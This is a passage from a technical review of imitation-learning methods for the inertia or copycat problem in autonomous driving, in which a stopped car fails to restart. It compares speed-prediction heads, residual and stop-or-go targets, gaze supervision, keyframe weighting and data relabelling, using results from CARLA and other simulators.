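The method worked well on simulated robots whose inputs were joint positions. It raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 for the Hopper robot and from 592 to 1,296 for a two-legged walking robot. Hopper was also another case in which a worse open-loop score went with better behaviour. With the adversary but no bottleneck, the policy's error in predicting the next action on held-out data was about ten times that of the plain policy, but its reward was more than twice as high.

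HalfCheetah is closer to the inertia problem than the other robots because some of its plain imitators never started moving from rest. The full method raised its average reward from 820 to 1,250, but the bottleneck alone raised it to 1,260, so the adversary may have added nothing for this robot. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the improved versions still failed to start.

The results did not carry over to driving from camera images. In the 2021 CARLA tests, the method succeeded in 35.7 of every 100 drives, compared with 33.0 for the plain policy with earlier frames. Without a speed input, the figures were 27.4 and 25.7. Both differences are within the variation between runs. Chuang and colleagues found slightly fewer successes with the adversary than without it, and almost as many timeouts. They attribute this to the difficulty of adversarial training on large images. Wen and colleagues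 had acknowledged in 2020 that their gains with images were not significant.

### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues replaced the adversary with a different training target. Their policy has two streams, each with its own image network. The memory stream receives the current and earlier frames and learns to predict the change from the previous action to the current one, the residual rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy stream receives only the current frame and the memory stream's internal features mₜ, and outputs the action.

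The aim is for mₜ to contain information about the current action that the previous action doesn't already provide. Information theory expresses this as the conditional mutual information I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁), which is difficult to compute directly. Chuang and colleagues show that

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Once the previous action is known, knowing the current action aₜ is the same as knowing the change, or residual, rₜ, so rₜ can replace aₜ. The first term on the right depends only on the expert's data, so training can't alter it. The second term shrinks as mₜ gets better at predicting the residual. Training the memory stream to predict the residual therefore raises the lower bound on the desired information.

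Copying the last action doesn't help predict the residual target, because the last action is a poor guide to when the action will change. Training the policy stream could still make the memory stream copy past actions, so the researchers block the policy stream's training signal from reaching the memory stream and let only the residual target shape its features.

The method does not make starts more common in the data. In the red-light example, the residual is 0 on 304 frames and 0.7 on one, so a memory stream that always predicted no change would be right almost every time. Chuang and colleagues also note that their objective isn't guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action.

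The table shows how their policies' drives ended in dense traffic in the training town, per 100 drives. None of the policies received a speed reading. The published rows do not add up to exactly 100.

| Policy | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Plain policy with six earlier frames | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Dropout of earlier frames | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
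| Adversary | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Residual prediction increased successes by about 18 compared with the plain policy. Timeouts fell by about 13 and collisions by 5, so unlike dropout, it reduced standing still without causing more crashes. The lower timeout count is fairly direct evidence about inertia, because the researchers had seen many of the plain policy's cars stop and fail to restart. But they did not count failures to restart separately, and nearly a quarter of the drives still timed out.

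The advantage also held outside the training conditions, with successes rising from 15.3 to 25.7 per 100 drives in dense traffic in a new town. But the plain policy's results vary between studies, so comparisons are safest within one study. With speed withheld in the training town, Wen and colleagues measured 25.7 successes in 2021, while Chuang and colleagues measured 34.1.

The new policy also seemed to respond more to traffic lights. The light was green for 66.3% of its junction crossings, compared with 30.6% of the plain policy's. Like the 2019 red-light violation rate, this figure may leave out cars that never crossed, so it is weak evidence of whether stopped cars restart.

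Further tests raise doubts about why the method works. Chuang and colleagues retrained the memory stream to predict the previous action, the information they wanted to keep out. The policy still achieved 47.0 successes, compared with 34.1 for the plain policy. When they kept the residual target but let the policy stream's training signal reach the memory stream, the policy achieved 45.0.

The extra network capacity doesn't explain these results. A two-stream policy that received the earlier frames in both streams and had no residual target had only 23.7 successes, with 48.7 timeouts. In the better versions, the policy stream's own image network receives only the current frame. That network can't detect a standstill by comparing frames, so it has to learn from the scene itself. The improvement may therefore come more from keeping the current view separate from the history than from removing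 the previous action.

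## Adding speed prediction and stop-or-go prediction to training

Another group of remedies keeps the policy's inputs unchanged but trains the network to predict something in addition to the driving commands, such as the car's speed or the reason the expert has stopped. To predict this correctly, the network has to extract information from the image that it could otherwise ignore. Codevilla and colleagues proposed one such remedy in their 2019 study.

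### How the speed head of CILRS works

An auxiliary head is an extra network output, trained alongside the driving commands to shape the features they share. In CILRS, it predicts speed.

1. The image network turns the camera image into 512 numbers, the image features.
2. The speed head, a small network of its own, takes only these 512 numbers and predicts how fast the car is going now.
3. The command branch combines the image features with the measured speed and computes steering, throttle and brake.
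4. Training compares the commands with the expert's and the predicted speed with the measured one. Both errors adjust the image network.

The measured speed is both an input to the command branch and the training target for the speed head. The speed head can't copy the measurement, because the measurement isn't one of its inputs. The command branch doesn't receive the speed head's prediction, so the head affects driving only through the image features it helped train.

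With s, t, b and v for steering, throttle, brake and speed, and hats for the network's outputs, the combined loss for one frame is

L = w_s·|s − ŝ| + w_t·|t − t̂| + w_b·|b − b̂| + w_v·|v − v̂|

The 2019 paper does not give the weights. The open-source project OpenDILab weights steering at 0.5, throttle at 0.45, brake at 0.05 and speed at 0.05 in its version of CILRS, but the original values may differ. OpenDILab's *Source code for core.policy.cilrs_policy* follows the same design, with measured speed as both input and target. If that code measures speed in metres per second, an error of 1 metre per second adds as much to the loss as a throttle error of 0.11.

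### Why predicting the current speed might help a stopped car

Codevilla and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the speed-prediction head makes the image features carry information related to speed. The policy would then depend less on the speed input and could use visual cues that correlate with the car's speed, such as free space, curves and the state of traffic lights.

A single image shows no motion, so the speed-prediction head has to infer the speed from the scene. A red light just ahead usually means the car is stopped, and an open road usually means it is doing about 35 km/h. Recognising the light's colour improves the driving commands mainly on the few frames in which a stopped car starts, but it improves the speed prediction on many more, including those in which the car drives through a green light without stopping. Adding the head therefore provides a much stronger training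 signal for encoding the colour.

But training the head to predict speed doesn't directly teach the network to start from a standstill. In the earlier red-light example, the car's speed is close to zero on the 300 waiting frames and on the 5 frames after the light changes, so the correct prediction is about zero on all 305. Training on the 5 starting frames even pushes the head towards predicting zero speed at a green light. Whatever the network learns about green lights has to come from other data, mostly from cars that were already moving.

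Other prediction targets would change sooner. The table shows what four of them would be in the same example.

| Prediction target | Waiting at red (300 frames) | Green, car still at rest (5 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| The car's current speed | 0 | About 0 |
| The car's speed at the next step | 0 | Slightly above 0 |
| How strongly the light holds the expert back, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The speed the expert is aiming for | 0 | 18 km/h or more |

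Even a good visual feature may go unused, because the measured speed still has a short path into the command branch and predicts the commands in the waiting frames almost perfectly. Training the prediction head can also strengthen features that correlate with standing still but aren't a reason for it, such as the view from a stop line. If the policy receives several frames, this training can also encourage it to infer its speed from them, as in the experiments by Chuang and colleagues.

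### Results with and without the speed head

To test the head, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network without it and called that version CILR. The table gives the percentage of successful NoCrash drives for policies trained on 10 hours of data.

| Town and weather | Traffic | Without speed head (CILR) | With speed head (CILRS) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known town, known weather | Empty | 92 | 97 | +5 |
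| | Regular | 72 | 83 | +11 |
| | Dense | 28 | 42 | +14 |
| Known town, new weather | Empty | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| | Regular | 69 | 77 | +8 |
| | Dense | 27 | 47 | +20 |
| New town, known weather | Empty | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| | Regular | 42 | 49 | +7 |
| | Dense | 12 | 23 | +11 |
| New town, new weather | Empty | 66 | 90 | +24 |
| | Regular | 54 | 56 | +2 |
| | Dense | 13 | 24 | +11 |

The version with the head did better in 11 of the 12 settings, by about 10 points on average. On CARLA's original, easier benchmark, it did better in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other 4. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such consistent results, but each individual gap is less certain because success rates vary so much between random seeds. The 2-point gain in regular traffic in the new town and weather could easily be noise.

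Codevilla and colleagues understate the effect in their text. They describe CILR as up to 14% worse than CILRS on NoCrash, but their table shows a gap of 24 points on the empty streets of the new town in new weather. The 14% figure matches the gap in dense traffic under training conditions. They kept the 14% claim in the published conference version, where the table also contradicts it.

These figures are all success rates, and the study breaks down failures for CILRS but not for CILR, so we can't tell how many of the extra successful drives would otherwise have ended with the car stuck. On the empty streets, where the gain was 24 points, 34% of CILR's drives failed. With no other road users to hit, those cars either ran out of time or hit a fixed object. The head may have prevented either kind of failure, since features that show curves and free space should also help with steering.

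Codevilla and colleagues call the speed prediction head "not a final solution" because they still saw cars get stuck with it. The problem also still grew with more data. The CILRS policy that timed out in 42% of drives after 100 hours of training had the speed head.

### Whether the speed head causes collisions

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera and colleagues object that speed prediction leads to a high collision rate, "likely due to overcompensation of inertia". On this view, speed prediction makes the car so ready to move that it collides with things.

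Testing this would require CILR's collision rate, which neither paper reports, though the reported success rates limit what it could be. In dense traffic under training conditions, CILRS crashed in about 56% of drives, while CILR failed in 72%, through either collisions or timeouts. The speed prediction head could have added collisions there only if more than about 16% of CILR's drives timed out. That is possible, but it would mean that CILR often got stuck even in the town it was trained in.

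Cultrera and colleagues compare CILRS with two of their own networks, a baseline and a full model. The table gives their figures per 100 drives in the known town, with all types of collision added together.

| Weather | Traffic | Collisions: CILRS | Collisions: baseline | Collisions: full model | Timeouts: CILRS | Timeouts: baseline | Timeouts: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Empty | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
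| | Regular | 17 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| | Dense | 55 | 54 | 44 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| New | Empty | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| | Regular | 22 | 34 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| | Dense | 49 | 57 | 56 | 4 | 11 | 2 |

(In the last row, the full model's published successes and failures add up to 110, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

CILRS crashed about twice as often as the full model in regular traffic. But the baseline, which has no speed head, crashed more often than CILRS in five of the six settings. The networks also differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence that the speed head caused the extra crashes.

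### Training a network on the reasons for stopping

The full model of Cultrera and colleagues replaces speed prediction with predicting whether anything still requires the car to wait, which is closer to the decision a stopped driver faces. The model is a transformer, a type of network that processes a set of items called tokens and updates each one using information from the others. It uses 72 tokens for the image, one per region, and a state token that holds the car's speed and its previous steering, throttle and brake commands.

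This design gives the network its own previous action, an input that made policies worse in experiments by de Haan and colleagues. The model then computes its commands in two stages.

1. The first stage combines the state token with the image tokens. From the updated state token, it predicts three numbers between 0 and 1 for how strongly a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle is holding the expert back.
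2. The second stage receives the updated state token and predicts steering, throttle and brake.

The correct values for the first stage come from the CARLA100 dataset, which records all three numbers for every frame. With S for the recorded values and Ŝ for the predictions, the stop-or-go loss is

L_stop = ( |S_light − Ŝ_light| + |S_pedestrian − Ŝ_pedestrian| + |S_vehicle − Ŝ_vehicle| ) / 3

S_light should drop to 0 when the light turns green, while the car is still at rest, so this target separates waiting from starting. The imbalance between waiting and starting frames remains, but a speed of zero is less sufficient as a shortcut here because the network also needs the image to determine whether the car has stopped for a light, a pedestrian or a vehicle.

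Training also uses what Cultrera and colleagues call a command coherency module, a small network that predicts the car's next speed from its current speed and the three commands. They train this module first, freeze it, and then use it to discourage commands that conflict with each other. The total loss is

L = 0.8·L_commands + 0.1·L_coherency + 0.1·L_stop

The stop-or-go loss needs labels that ordinary driving recordings lack. In CARLA, the scripted expert outputs its reason for slowing down, but someone would have to add the reasons to recordings of human drivers. The speed head of CILRS needs only speedometer readings as labels. Cultrera and colleagues class their model with methods that use only camera images and the car's own state, which is accurate for driving, but training also requires the stop-or-go labels.

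### What the stop-or-go model achieved

Cultrera and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful drives in regular traffic.

| Version | Known town, known weather | Known town, new weather | New town, known weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90 | 88 | 54 | 58 |
| No noise on the state inputs | 88 | 72 | 48 | 40 |
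| No coherency module | 60 | 52 | 32 | 36 |
| No stop-or-go loss | 56 | 46 | 28 | 24 |
| Random numbers as the state token | 50 | 46 | 24 | 16 |
| Single stage (the baseline) | 60 | 56 | 36 | 32 |

Without the stop-or-go loss, the two-stage model did slightly worse than the single-stage baseline. The first stage therefore helped because of what it learned to predict rather than because it added layers. Replacing the car's state with random numbers did the most damage in three of the four settings and tied for the most in the fourth, so this model also relied on the car's speed and recent commands.

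The coherency module mattered almost as much as the stop-or-go loss, although it has nothing to do with why the car stops. When Cultrera and colleagues recorded one drive of about 3,000 frames without the module, the policy often pressed the throttle and brake together. With the module, this almost disappeared. A policy that presses both pedals at a green light could stay stopped even though it had responded to the light, so the module may itself have prevented some inertia failures.

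The paper reports inertia rates only for the baseline and the full model. In known weather, the rate fell from 17% to 1% on empty streets, from 9% to 1% in regular traffic and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. In new weather, the published rates for the same three conditions fell from 40% to 8%, from 20% to 2% and from 22% to 4%. These new-weather rates are twice the timeout rates in the paper's other table and, as explained earlier, probably reflect a calculation error. The fall is still large if these rates are halved, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the stop-or-go loss from that of the second stage.

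The baseline timed out most on empty streets, in both kinds of weather. Cultrera and colleagues explain that in an empty town only the traffic light changes, whereas in traffic, other vehicles moving can prompt a stuck car to start. This explanation fits the feedback loop described earlier.

However, the baseline got stuck far more often than CILRS. In the same six settings, CILRS timed out in at most 4% of drives, and the full stop-or-go model in at most 6%. The stop-or-go model therefore reduced the baseline's timeouts to about the level of CILRS, but judged by timeouts alone, it did not improve on the speed head.

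Red-light violations make the result look better. On empty streets under training conditions, the full model crossed 14% of lights on red and the baseline 38%. CILRS crossed 47% when trained on 10 hours of data, which is the fair comparison. The 27% listed in the paper is for the version trained on 100 hours. A car that runs more red lights has fewer restarts to make, so the low timeout rate of CILRS partly reflects an easier task. The full model stopped more often and still timed out in only 1% of those drives, which is good evidence that it usually started again.

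Its advantage shrank in the new town and weather, where it crossed 52% of lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour CILRS. Cultrera and colleagues don't report timeouts or inertia rates for the new town, where CILRS got stuck most often after training on more data.

### Predicting a speed and leaving the pedals to a controller

The Causal Imitative Model (CIM) of Samsami and colleagues uses a predicted speed to drive the car. An existing imitation model, DIM, plans the path, and a separate set of networks predicts how fast the car should follow it.

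1. A simulated view from above shows the surrounding vehicles as boxes.
2. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it, reduces this view to 128 numbers. An added penalty encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the scene.
3. A statistical test selects the numbers that help predict the expert's speed.
4. A small network takes the last three values of each selected number and predicts the car's speed at the next step.
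5. A controller compares the prediction with the speedometer and operates the pedals.

With v̂ for the predicted speed and v for the measured one, the controller computes

e = v̂ − v

The controller presses the throttle if e, the predicted speed minus the measured speed, is positive and the brake otherwise. The measured speed is used only at this last step, where a low reading leads to more throttle. If the car is stopped and the predicted speed is 3 metres per second, e is 3 and the car accelerates. A low speed therefore can't hold the car back as it does in CILRS. The car stays still only if the network predicts a speed near zero based on the surrounding traffic.

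The selection step uses Granger causality, which counts one quantity as a cause of another if knowing its past improves predictions of the other's future. Two of the 128 numbers passed this test. Changing the first moved the vehicles ahead of and behind the car in the reconstructed view, and changing the second altered how many vehicles were ahead. Both are sensible influences on speed. But the test identifies true causes only if the data include everything that might affect the expert's speed, and CIM leaves out the colour of traffic lights.

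In the earlier comparison, CIM had an inertia rate of 6% and a collision rate of 14% in Town 1, while DIM had an inertia rate of 40%. Samsami and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's use of causes. To test the selection step, they trained a version that predicts speed from all 128 numbers. This version had less inertia than CIM but more collisions in both towns. Its inertia rate was 4% in each town, and its collision rate was 18% in Town 1 and 38% in Town 2. In Town 2, CIM had an inertia rate of 7% and a collision rate of 31%.

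Causal selection does not explain the fall in inertia, since the version without it got stuck slightly less often. Selection may have reduced collisions a little. It also seemed to reduce them when the researchers adapted both versions to a third town using only 100 samples. Collisions there were 9% with selection and 16% without it, but inertia was about the same, at 20% and 22%.

A more likely explanation is that the model separates the speed decision from the speedometer and has a clear view of nearby vehicles, though the experiments don't isolate either factor. The controller is not enough by itself, since Samsami and colleagues' variant with the same controller but an ordinary autoencoder, without the stronger penalty, got stuck in 77% of tasks in Town 1. That variant still selected only some of the autoencoder's numbers, and those may have lacked the information needed to predict when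 to move. Giving the speed network all 128 numbers from the ordinary autoencoder would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### Choosing among target speeds

Jaeger and colleagues' network also uses a controller to operate the pedals, but it predicts the expert's target speed rather than the car's next speed. It assigns probabilities to the four target speeds listed earlier, from 0 km/h for stopping to 29 km/h for normal driving. The expert's target jumps from 0 to a driving speed as soon as the way is clear, so even the first frame of a start has a driving speed as its label.

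Whether a stopped car starts could depend on how the controller uses the predicted probabilities. Suppose that at a green light the network assigns a 60% probability to staying stopped and 40% to driving at 18 km/h. A controller that picks the most probable speed keeps the car still, while one that takes the weighted average sets a target of 7.2 km/h, so the car moves off. At a red light, however, averaging might let the car creep forward, because even a 10% probability of 18 km/h would give a target of 1.8 km/h.

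Jaeger and colleagues introduced the average to reduce collisions. With it, the car hit other vehicles 0.83 times per kilometre, compared with 1.25 when the controller followed the most probable speed. They did not measure restarting in this comparison, but route completion was 88% either way, which gives no sign that averaging freed many stuck cars.

On routes in two towns withheld from training, the complete TransFuser++ system had no blocked events, while the paper's version of the older TransFuser had 0.21 per kilometre. TransFuser++ also passes image features to the planner differently, and it was trained with more varied camera positions, a longer schedule and three times as much data. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference. Some blocked events also come from traffic, since the scripted expert had 0.08 per kilometre.

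### Using a driver's gaze as a training signal

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used human gaze as an extra training signal. They recorded where people looked while driving in CARLA and trained a network to give more weight to the same parts of the image, on the premise that drivers look at what matters for their next action. A driver waiting at a red light often watches the light, whose colour a policy can otherwise fail to use.

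For each frame, they build a map that is brightest where the driver is looking, with fainter spots for places the driver looked shortly before or afterwards. They include later glances because people tend to look next at things that are about to matter. A second map shows how active the network's last image layer is in each region. Training adds the squared difference between the two maps to the usual imitation loss:

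L = L_imitation + λ·L_gaze

Here λ sets the strength of the gaze term. The network needs gaze recordings only during training, so the finished policy can drive with an ordinary camera.

Gaze training helped more in Atari games when the screen displayed the previous action, a shortcut that de Haan and colleagues also planted in their experiments. It raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain behaviour cloning in these modified games, compared with 13.0% in the normal versions. Players had no reason to look at the displayed action, so the gaze term discouraged the network from using it.

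For driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 71 minutes of demonstrations on 10 tasks that they considered especially likely to cause causal confusion. The driving score rose by 8.2% on routes seen in training and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one model per method, so they could not measure how much the result depends on the random seed. They also do not report the inertia rate, timeouts or successful restarts, which cannot be inferred from the driving score because it combines too many things.

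Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information comes from the past. Gaze can guide a network towards one part of an image and away from another, but two nearly identical frames can show that the car is stopped even when the network uses only the part of the image showing the traffic light. The gaze term also doesn't discourage the network from using a speed reading that enters as a separate number, because that number isn't part of the image.

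## Changing which frames the policy learns from

Besides changing the network's inputs or prediction targets, researchers have changed the training frames by deleting some, giving others more weight, correcting labels or collecting new frames while the policy drives. In CARLA, policies with several input frames were much more successful when training gave extra weight to frames where the expert's action changes. Cruder ways of rebalancing the data made driving worse.

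### Deleting stationary frames

In the earlier red-light example, the car waits for 300 frames, then stays at rest for 5 more after the light turns green, while the expert applies a throttle of 0.7. If an engineer deletes all but 12 of the waiting frames, the average throttle at zero speed rises from 0.011 to 0.21, which would move a car that needs 0.2 to start. But a network that relied on speed alone would apply the same throttle at a red light.

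Deletion therefore helps only if the network also learns to read the light, but it also increases how much reading the light lowers the error. On all 305 frames, a network that reads the light perfectly has an average squared error only 0.008 lower than one with the best constant output. On the 17 frames left after deletion, the difference is 0.10.

Deleting stationary frames also removes examples that teach the car to wait. These frames show red lights in rain and low sun, pedestrians in the road and obstacles in the lane, and some of these situations may appear in only a few stops. Random deletion leaves fewer examples of each. Deleting every stationary frame would also remove the first half-second of every start, when the car is still at rest.

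In *Imitation Learning for End to End Vehicle Longitudinal Control with Forward Camera*, George, Buhet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to control the speed of a real car and shortened only the runs of frames in which the car stood behind another car, since these all show the same rear end and add almost nothing. Their recordings lacked examples of stopping closer to an obstacle, so they created some by enlarging the last frame of a stop step by step and labelling each copy with a speed of zero. On a test track with a moving barrier, the car needed about one human intervention a day over several tens of laps. They did not separately test the effect of shortening the runs.

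*BLUE* (Ling, Yang et al., 2026) thins out repetitive frames. When L consecutive frames have nearly identical features inside the network, it keeps max(2, ⌈√L⌉) of them. A 30-second wait shrinks from 300 frames to 18 and a 5-second wait from 50 to 8, so long waits dominate the training data less. The paper uses this method to train a small network that decides when a driving model should generate text, and does not test it on the driving policy itself. A traffic light covers few pixels, so the features might barely change when it turns green. The 300 waiting frames and the 5 starting frames after them might then count as one run, and the 18 frames kept could easily include none of the starting frames, which the policy needs to learn to restart.

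### Giving changepoints more weight

In 2021, Wen and colleagues kept every frame but changed its weight in training. Under their changepoint inequality, copying is the better strategy when changepoints are rare, so giving those frames extra weight increases the penalty for copying. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a small two-layer network ψ to predict the expert's next action from the expert's past actions alone, without images.
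2. Compute its squared error on every frame, APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)². A large action prediction error (APE) marks a likely changepoint.
3. Convert the error into a weight wₜ. A step function gives a fixed weight W to the frames with the largest errors and 1 to all others. A softmax function makes the weight grow smoothly with the error.
4. Train the driving policy to minimise Σₜ wₜ·(π(õₜ) − aₜ)², where õₜ contains the current frame and several earlier ones.

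The softmax weights are wᵢ = exp(k·APEᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·APEⱼ), where the sum covers one training batch and the constant k sets how steeply the weight rises with APE. For CARLA, Wen and colleagues used the step function and gave the top 10% of frames a weight of 5, so those frames had about 36% of the total weight. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes, and the finished policy runs exactly like one trained without weights.

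In the red-light example, the changepoint is the first green frame, where copying the last action is off by 0.7. Giving that frame a weight of 5 raises the average squared error of copying from 0.0016 to (5 × 0.49) / 309, or 0.0079. A policy that times every start correctly but sets the pedal wrong by 0.05 has an error of 0.0025 with or without the weight, so copying no longer has the lower loss.

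The result depends on the loss function. Under absolute error, which Wen and colleagues used to train their CARLA policies, copying would still have the lower loss in this example, at 0.011 against 0.050. The weighting raises the loss from copying but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy won't copy.

Keyframe weighting also does less to weaken the rule that links zero speed to no throttle. That rule fails on all 5 starting frames, but only the first gets extra weight, so their combined weight is 9, compared with 300 for the waiting frames. The best constant output at zero speed is still 0 under absolute error, and only 0.020 under squared error. Keyframe weighting is therefore better suited to policies that copy from earlier frames than to a single-frame policy with a speed input.

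### What the weighting achieved in CARLA

The table shows Wen and colleagues' results in dense NoCrash traffic, per 100 drives. All policies received the car's speed, except in the last column. As before, most drives that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision ran out of time.

| Training | Successes | Collisions | Neither | Average speed | Successes, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
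| Single frame, no weighting | 42.7 | 48.4 | 9 | 15.6 km/h | 9.2 |
| Several frames, no weighting | 33.0 | 52.1 | 15 | 11.8 km/h | 25.7 |
| Several frames, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 42.6 | 14 | 14.9 km/h | 36.8 |
| Several frames, general changepoint detector | 28.7 | 36.7 | 35 | 10.1 km/h | 20.0 |
| Several frames, weighting by action frequency | 20.3 | 26.0 | 54 | 9.2 km/h | 14.7 |
| Several frames, boosting | 3.0 | 19.3 | 78 | 1.9 km/h | 10.0 |

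When the policy received the car's speed as an input, keyframe weighting recovered the performance lost by adding earlier frames, but gained little beyond that. The weighted policy led the single-frame policy by less than one point, far less than the single-frame policy's spread of about 9 points between runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that the expert recorded CARLA100 largely in light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image. A single-frame policy with a speed input already has that information. When they withheld the speed, the policy needed the earlier frames, and the weighted policy did clearly better than both alternatives.

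The weighting had the intended effect on errors in held-out recordings. When the policy was given the speed, the weighting reduced the squared error at changepoints from 0.048 to 0.037 and raised it on other frames from 0.010 to 0.013. The average error over all frames rose slightly, although the car drove better. The weighted policy's actions were also harder to predict from its past actions, with an error of 0.0119, compared with 0.0097 for the unweighted policy and 0.0160 for the expert.

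The evidence on restarting is less consistent. When the policy was given the car's speed, the number of drives that ended in neither success nor a collision barely changed, so nearly all the gain came from fewer crashes. When it wasn't, that number rose from about 13 to 18. Cars that avoid a crash have more time to get stuck, which may hide an improvement in restarting. But in Chuang and colleagues' tests, which also withheld the speed, keyframe weighting reduced timeouts from 36.1 to 24.8 per 100 drives, while collisions rose from 30.2 to 33.9.

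The most direct observation comes from the simple simulation with one car and one traffic light. Wen and colleagues report that keyframe weighting removed the failures to restart they had seen there and that the success rate rose from 95.1% to 97.8%.

### Why other weightings did worse

Giving rare actions more weight is a standard way to handle unbalanced data. Wen and colleagues sorted the expert's actions into six groups, intended to match going straight, turning left, turning right, accelerating, slowing down and parking. They weighted each frame by the total number of frames divided by the number in its group, so every group has the same total weight. A frame from a group with 1% of the data counts 50 times as much as one from a group with half the data.

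These weights do not depend on when an action occurs. A throttle of 0.7 on the first green frame gets the same weight as the same throttle halfway down the street, where copying the last action works well. The weighted policy was slow, and more than half of its drives ended in neither success nor a collision. Rare braking actions may have gained too much influence, but Wen and colleagues do not report the size of each group or explain the result.

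Boosting trains a series of policies, each with more weight on the frames that earlier ones got wrong. A frame can have a large error because it is a changepoint, but also because the scene is hard to interpret or the expert reacted to something outside the camera's view. Repeated rounds can shift the training toward such frames and away from normal driving. This may explain why the boosted policy averaged only 1.9 km/h. Keyframe weighting computes its errors once, from actions alone, so a confusing image doesn't raise a frame's weight.

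Keyframe weighting can also fail. The policy behaves as it did without weighting if the weights are too flat, and learns too little from the ordinary frames that make up most of the data if they are too steep. With weights that were too steep, Wen and colleagues saw some policies fail even to stay in their lane. Weights of 4, 5 and 6 gave similar success rates in CARLA (41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%), but the form of the weighting function mattered for the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, where the step function lowered the average reward from 615 to 470 and the softmax function raised it to 819.

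Noisy labels are another risk. If a human driver's foot twitches on the pedal, past actions can't predict the twitch, so the method treats it as a changepoint and gives it extra weight. Wen and colleagues did not encounter this problem, but their experiments used programs as experts rather than human drivers.

### Rebalancing by speed and by situation

A related problem arises in policies that choose among target speeds. Training for TransFuser++ weighted each speed class in inverse proportion to its frequency, which gave a weight of 0.29 to a target speed of zero, 1.30 to 4 metres per second and 4.76 to 16. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on short routes in an unfamiliar town.

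The paper attributes this to a zero-speed class that mixes redundant frames with crucial ones. Most show a car that is already waiting, but some show it coming to a stop for a pedestrian or a stop sign. When the whole class has a low weight, ignoring short stops adds little to the training loss. The policies completed 98% to 99% of their routes with or without the weights, so few cars can have been stuck permanently. The experiment therefore mainly shows the danger of giving stationary frames too little weight.

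The same paper proposes a filter that selects frames by change instead of class. It keeps every frame whose target speed differs from the previous frame's by more than 0.1 metres per second, or whose planned path turns by more than 0.5 degrees. These make up about 40% of the data. The filter then keeps a random 14% of the rest, which leaves 51% of all frames.

In the red-light example, the filter keeps the changepoint and about 43 of the other 304 frames. This has nearly the same effect as keyframe weighting that gives the changepoint a weight of 7. But the filter compares each frame only with the one before, so it also keeps gradual changes that are predictable from several past actions.

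The policy scored 5.6 on the CARLA Leaderboard after twice as many passes through the smaller dataset, compared with 5.2 without filtering. The gain could be chance, because Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024, *CarLLaVA*) submitted one model to the same competition three times and got scores of 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. The result still supports the claim that the discarded half of the data added little.

CarLLaVA, a driving model built on a pretrained vision-language model, draws its training frames from groups called buckets. One contains starts from a standstill, and others contain red lights, stop signs and pedestrian hazards. Another draws from the whole dataset to keep some uneventful driving. This sampling reduces each training pass from 2.9 million frames to 650,000, and it can increase the share of starts without discarding the examples from which the car learns to wait. *SimLingo* (2025) uses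 the same buckets and adds one for older CARLA towns.

Renz and colleagues introduced the buckets to save computing time and do not compare restarts with and without them. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method but also reports no restart results. The method divides the data into domains, estimates how much adding data from each would improve a set of driving scores, and repeatedly adds data from the most useful domain. It outperformed other selection methods with up to 80% less data. In principle, it could give starts more weight if they formed a separate domain and one of the scores measured restarting.

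### Labels that start the car too early

Rebalancing relies on correct labels. For a policy that outputs a planned path, the label usually comes from the path the expert's car took next. If the light turns green one second after a frame, a two-second path label for that frame already shows the car pulling away, although the image still shows a red light. At 10 frames a second, up to 20 frames before each green light can have such a label. In the red-light example, that is four times the number of frames that show the car stopped at a green light. These labels weaken the link between the light's colour and the decision to go.

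In *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Chang, Kim and colleagues find the moment when the relevant light turns green or, if the light's state is uncertain, when a stationary car switches from braking to accelerating. They then correct the labels for a fixed interval before that moment, changing them to full braking and a path that stays in place.

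In the driving simulator MORAI, the average driving score over ten scenarios rose from 72.99 to 87.18, a gain of 14 points, or 19% (Chang and colleagues report approximately 14%). The score rose in all ten scenarios, including motorway driving and a roundabout, where traffic lights should matter less. They ran each scenario three times but don't report training the models more than once, so part of the gain may come from differences between training runs.

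The failures described in the paper are false starts, in which the original model tried to accelerate while the light was still red. The paper does not report how often cars failed to move on green. Relabelling could reduce those failures by making the colour of the light a more reliable guide, but it also adds more frames labelled "stay stopped".

George and colleagues had a different labelling problem, in which their car slowed slightly at a barrier even when it was open. They traced this to frames from just after the barrier opened, when the car was still slow and the barrier was no longer in view. Other recordings showed the car passing the same place at full speed, so the network learned a speed in between. Deleting the restart sequences fixed the unwanted braking. More examples of starting are therefore useful only if the camera shows why the car can go.

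### Letting the expert label the policy's own mistakes

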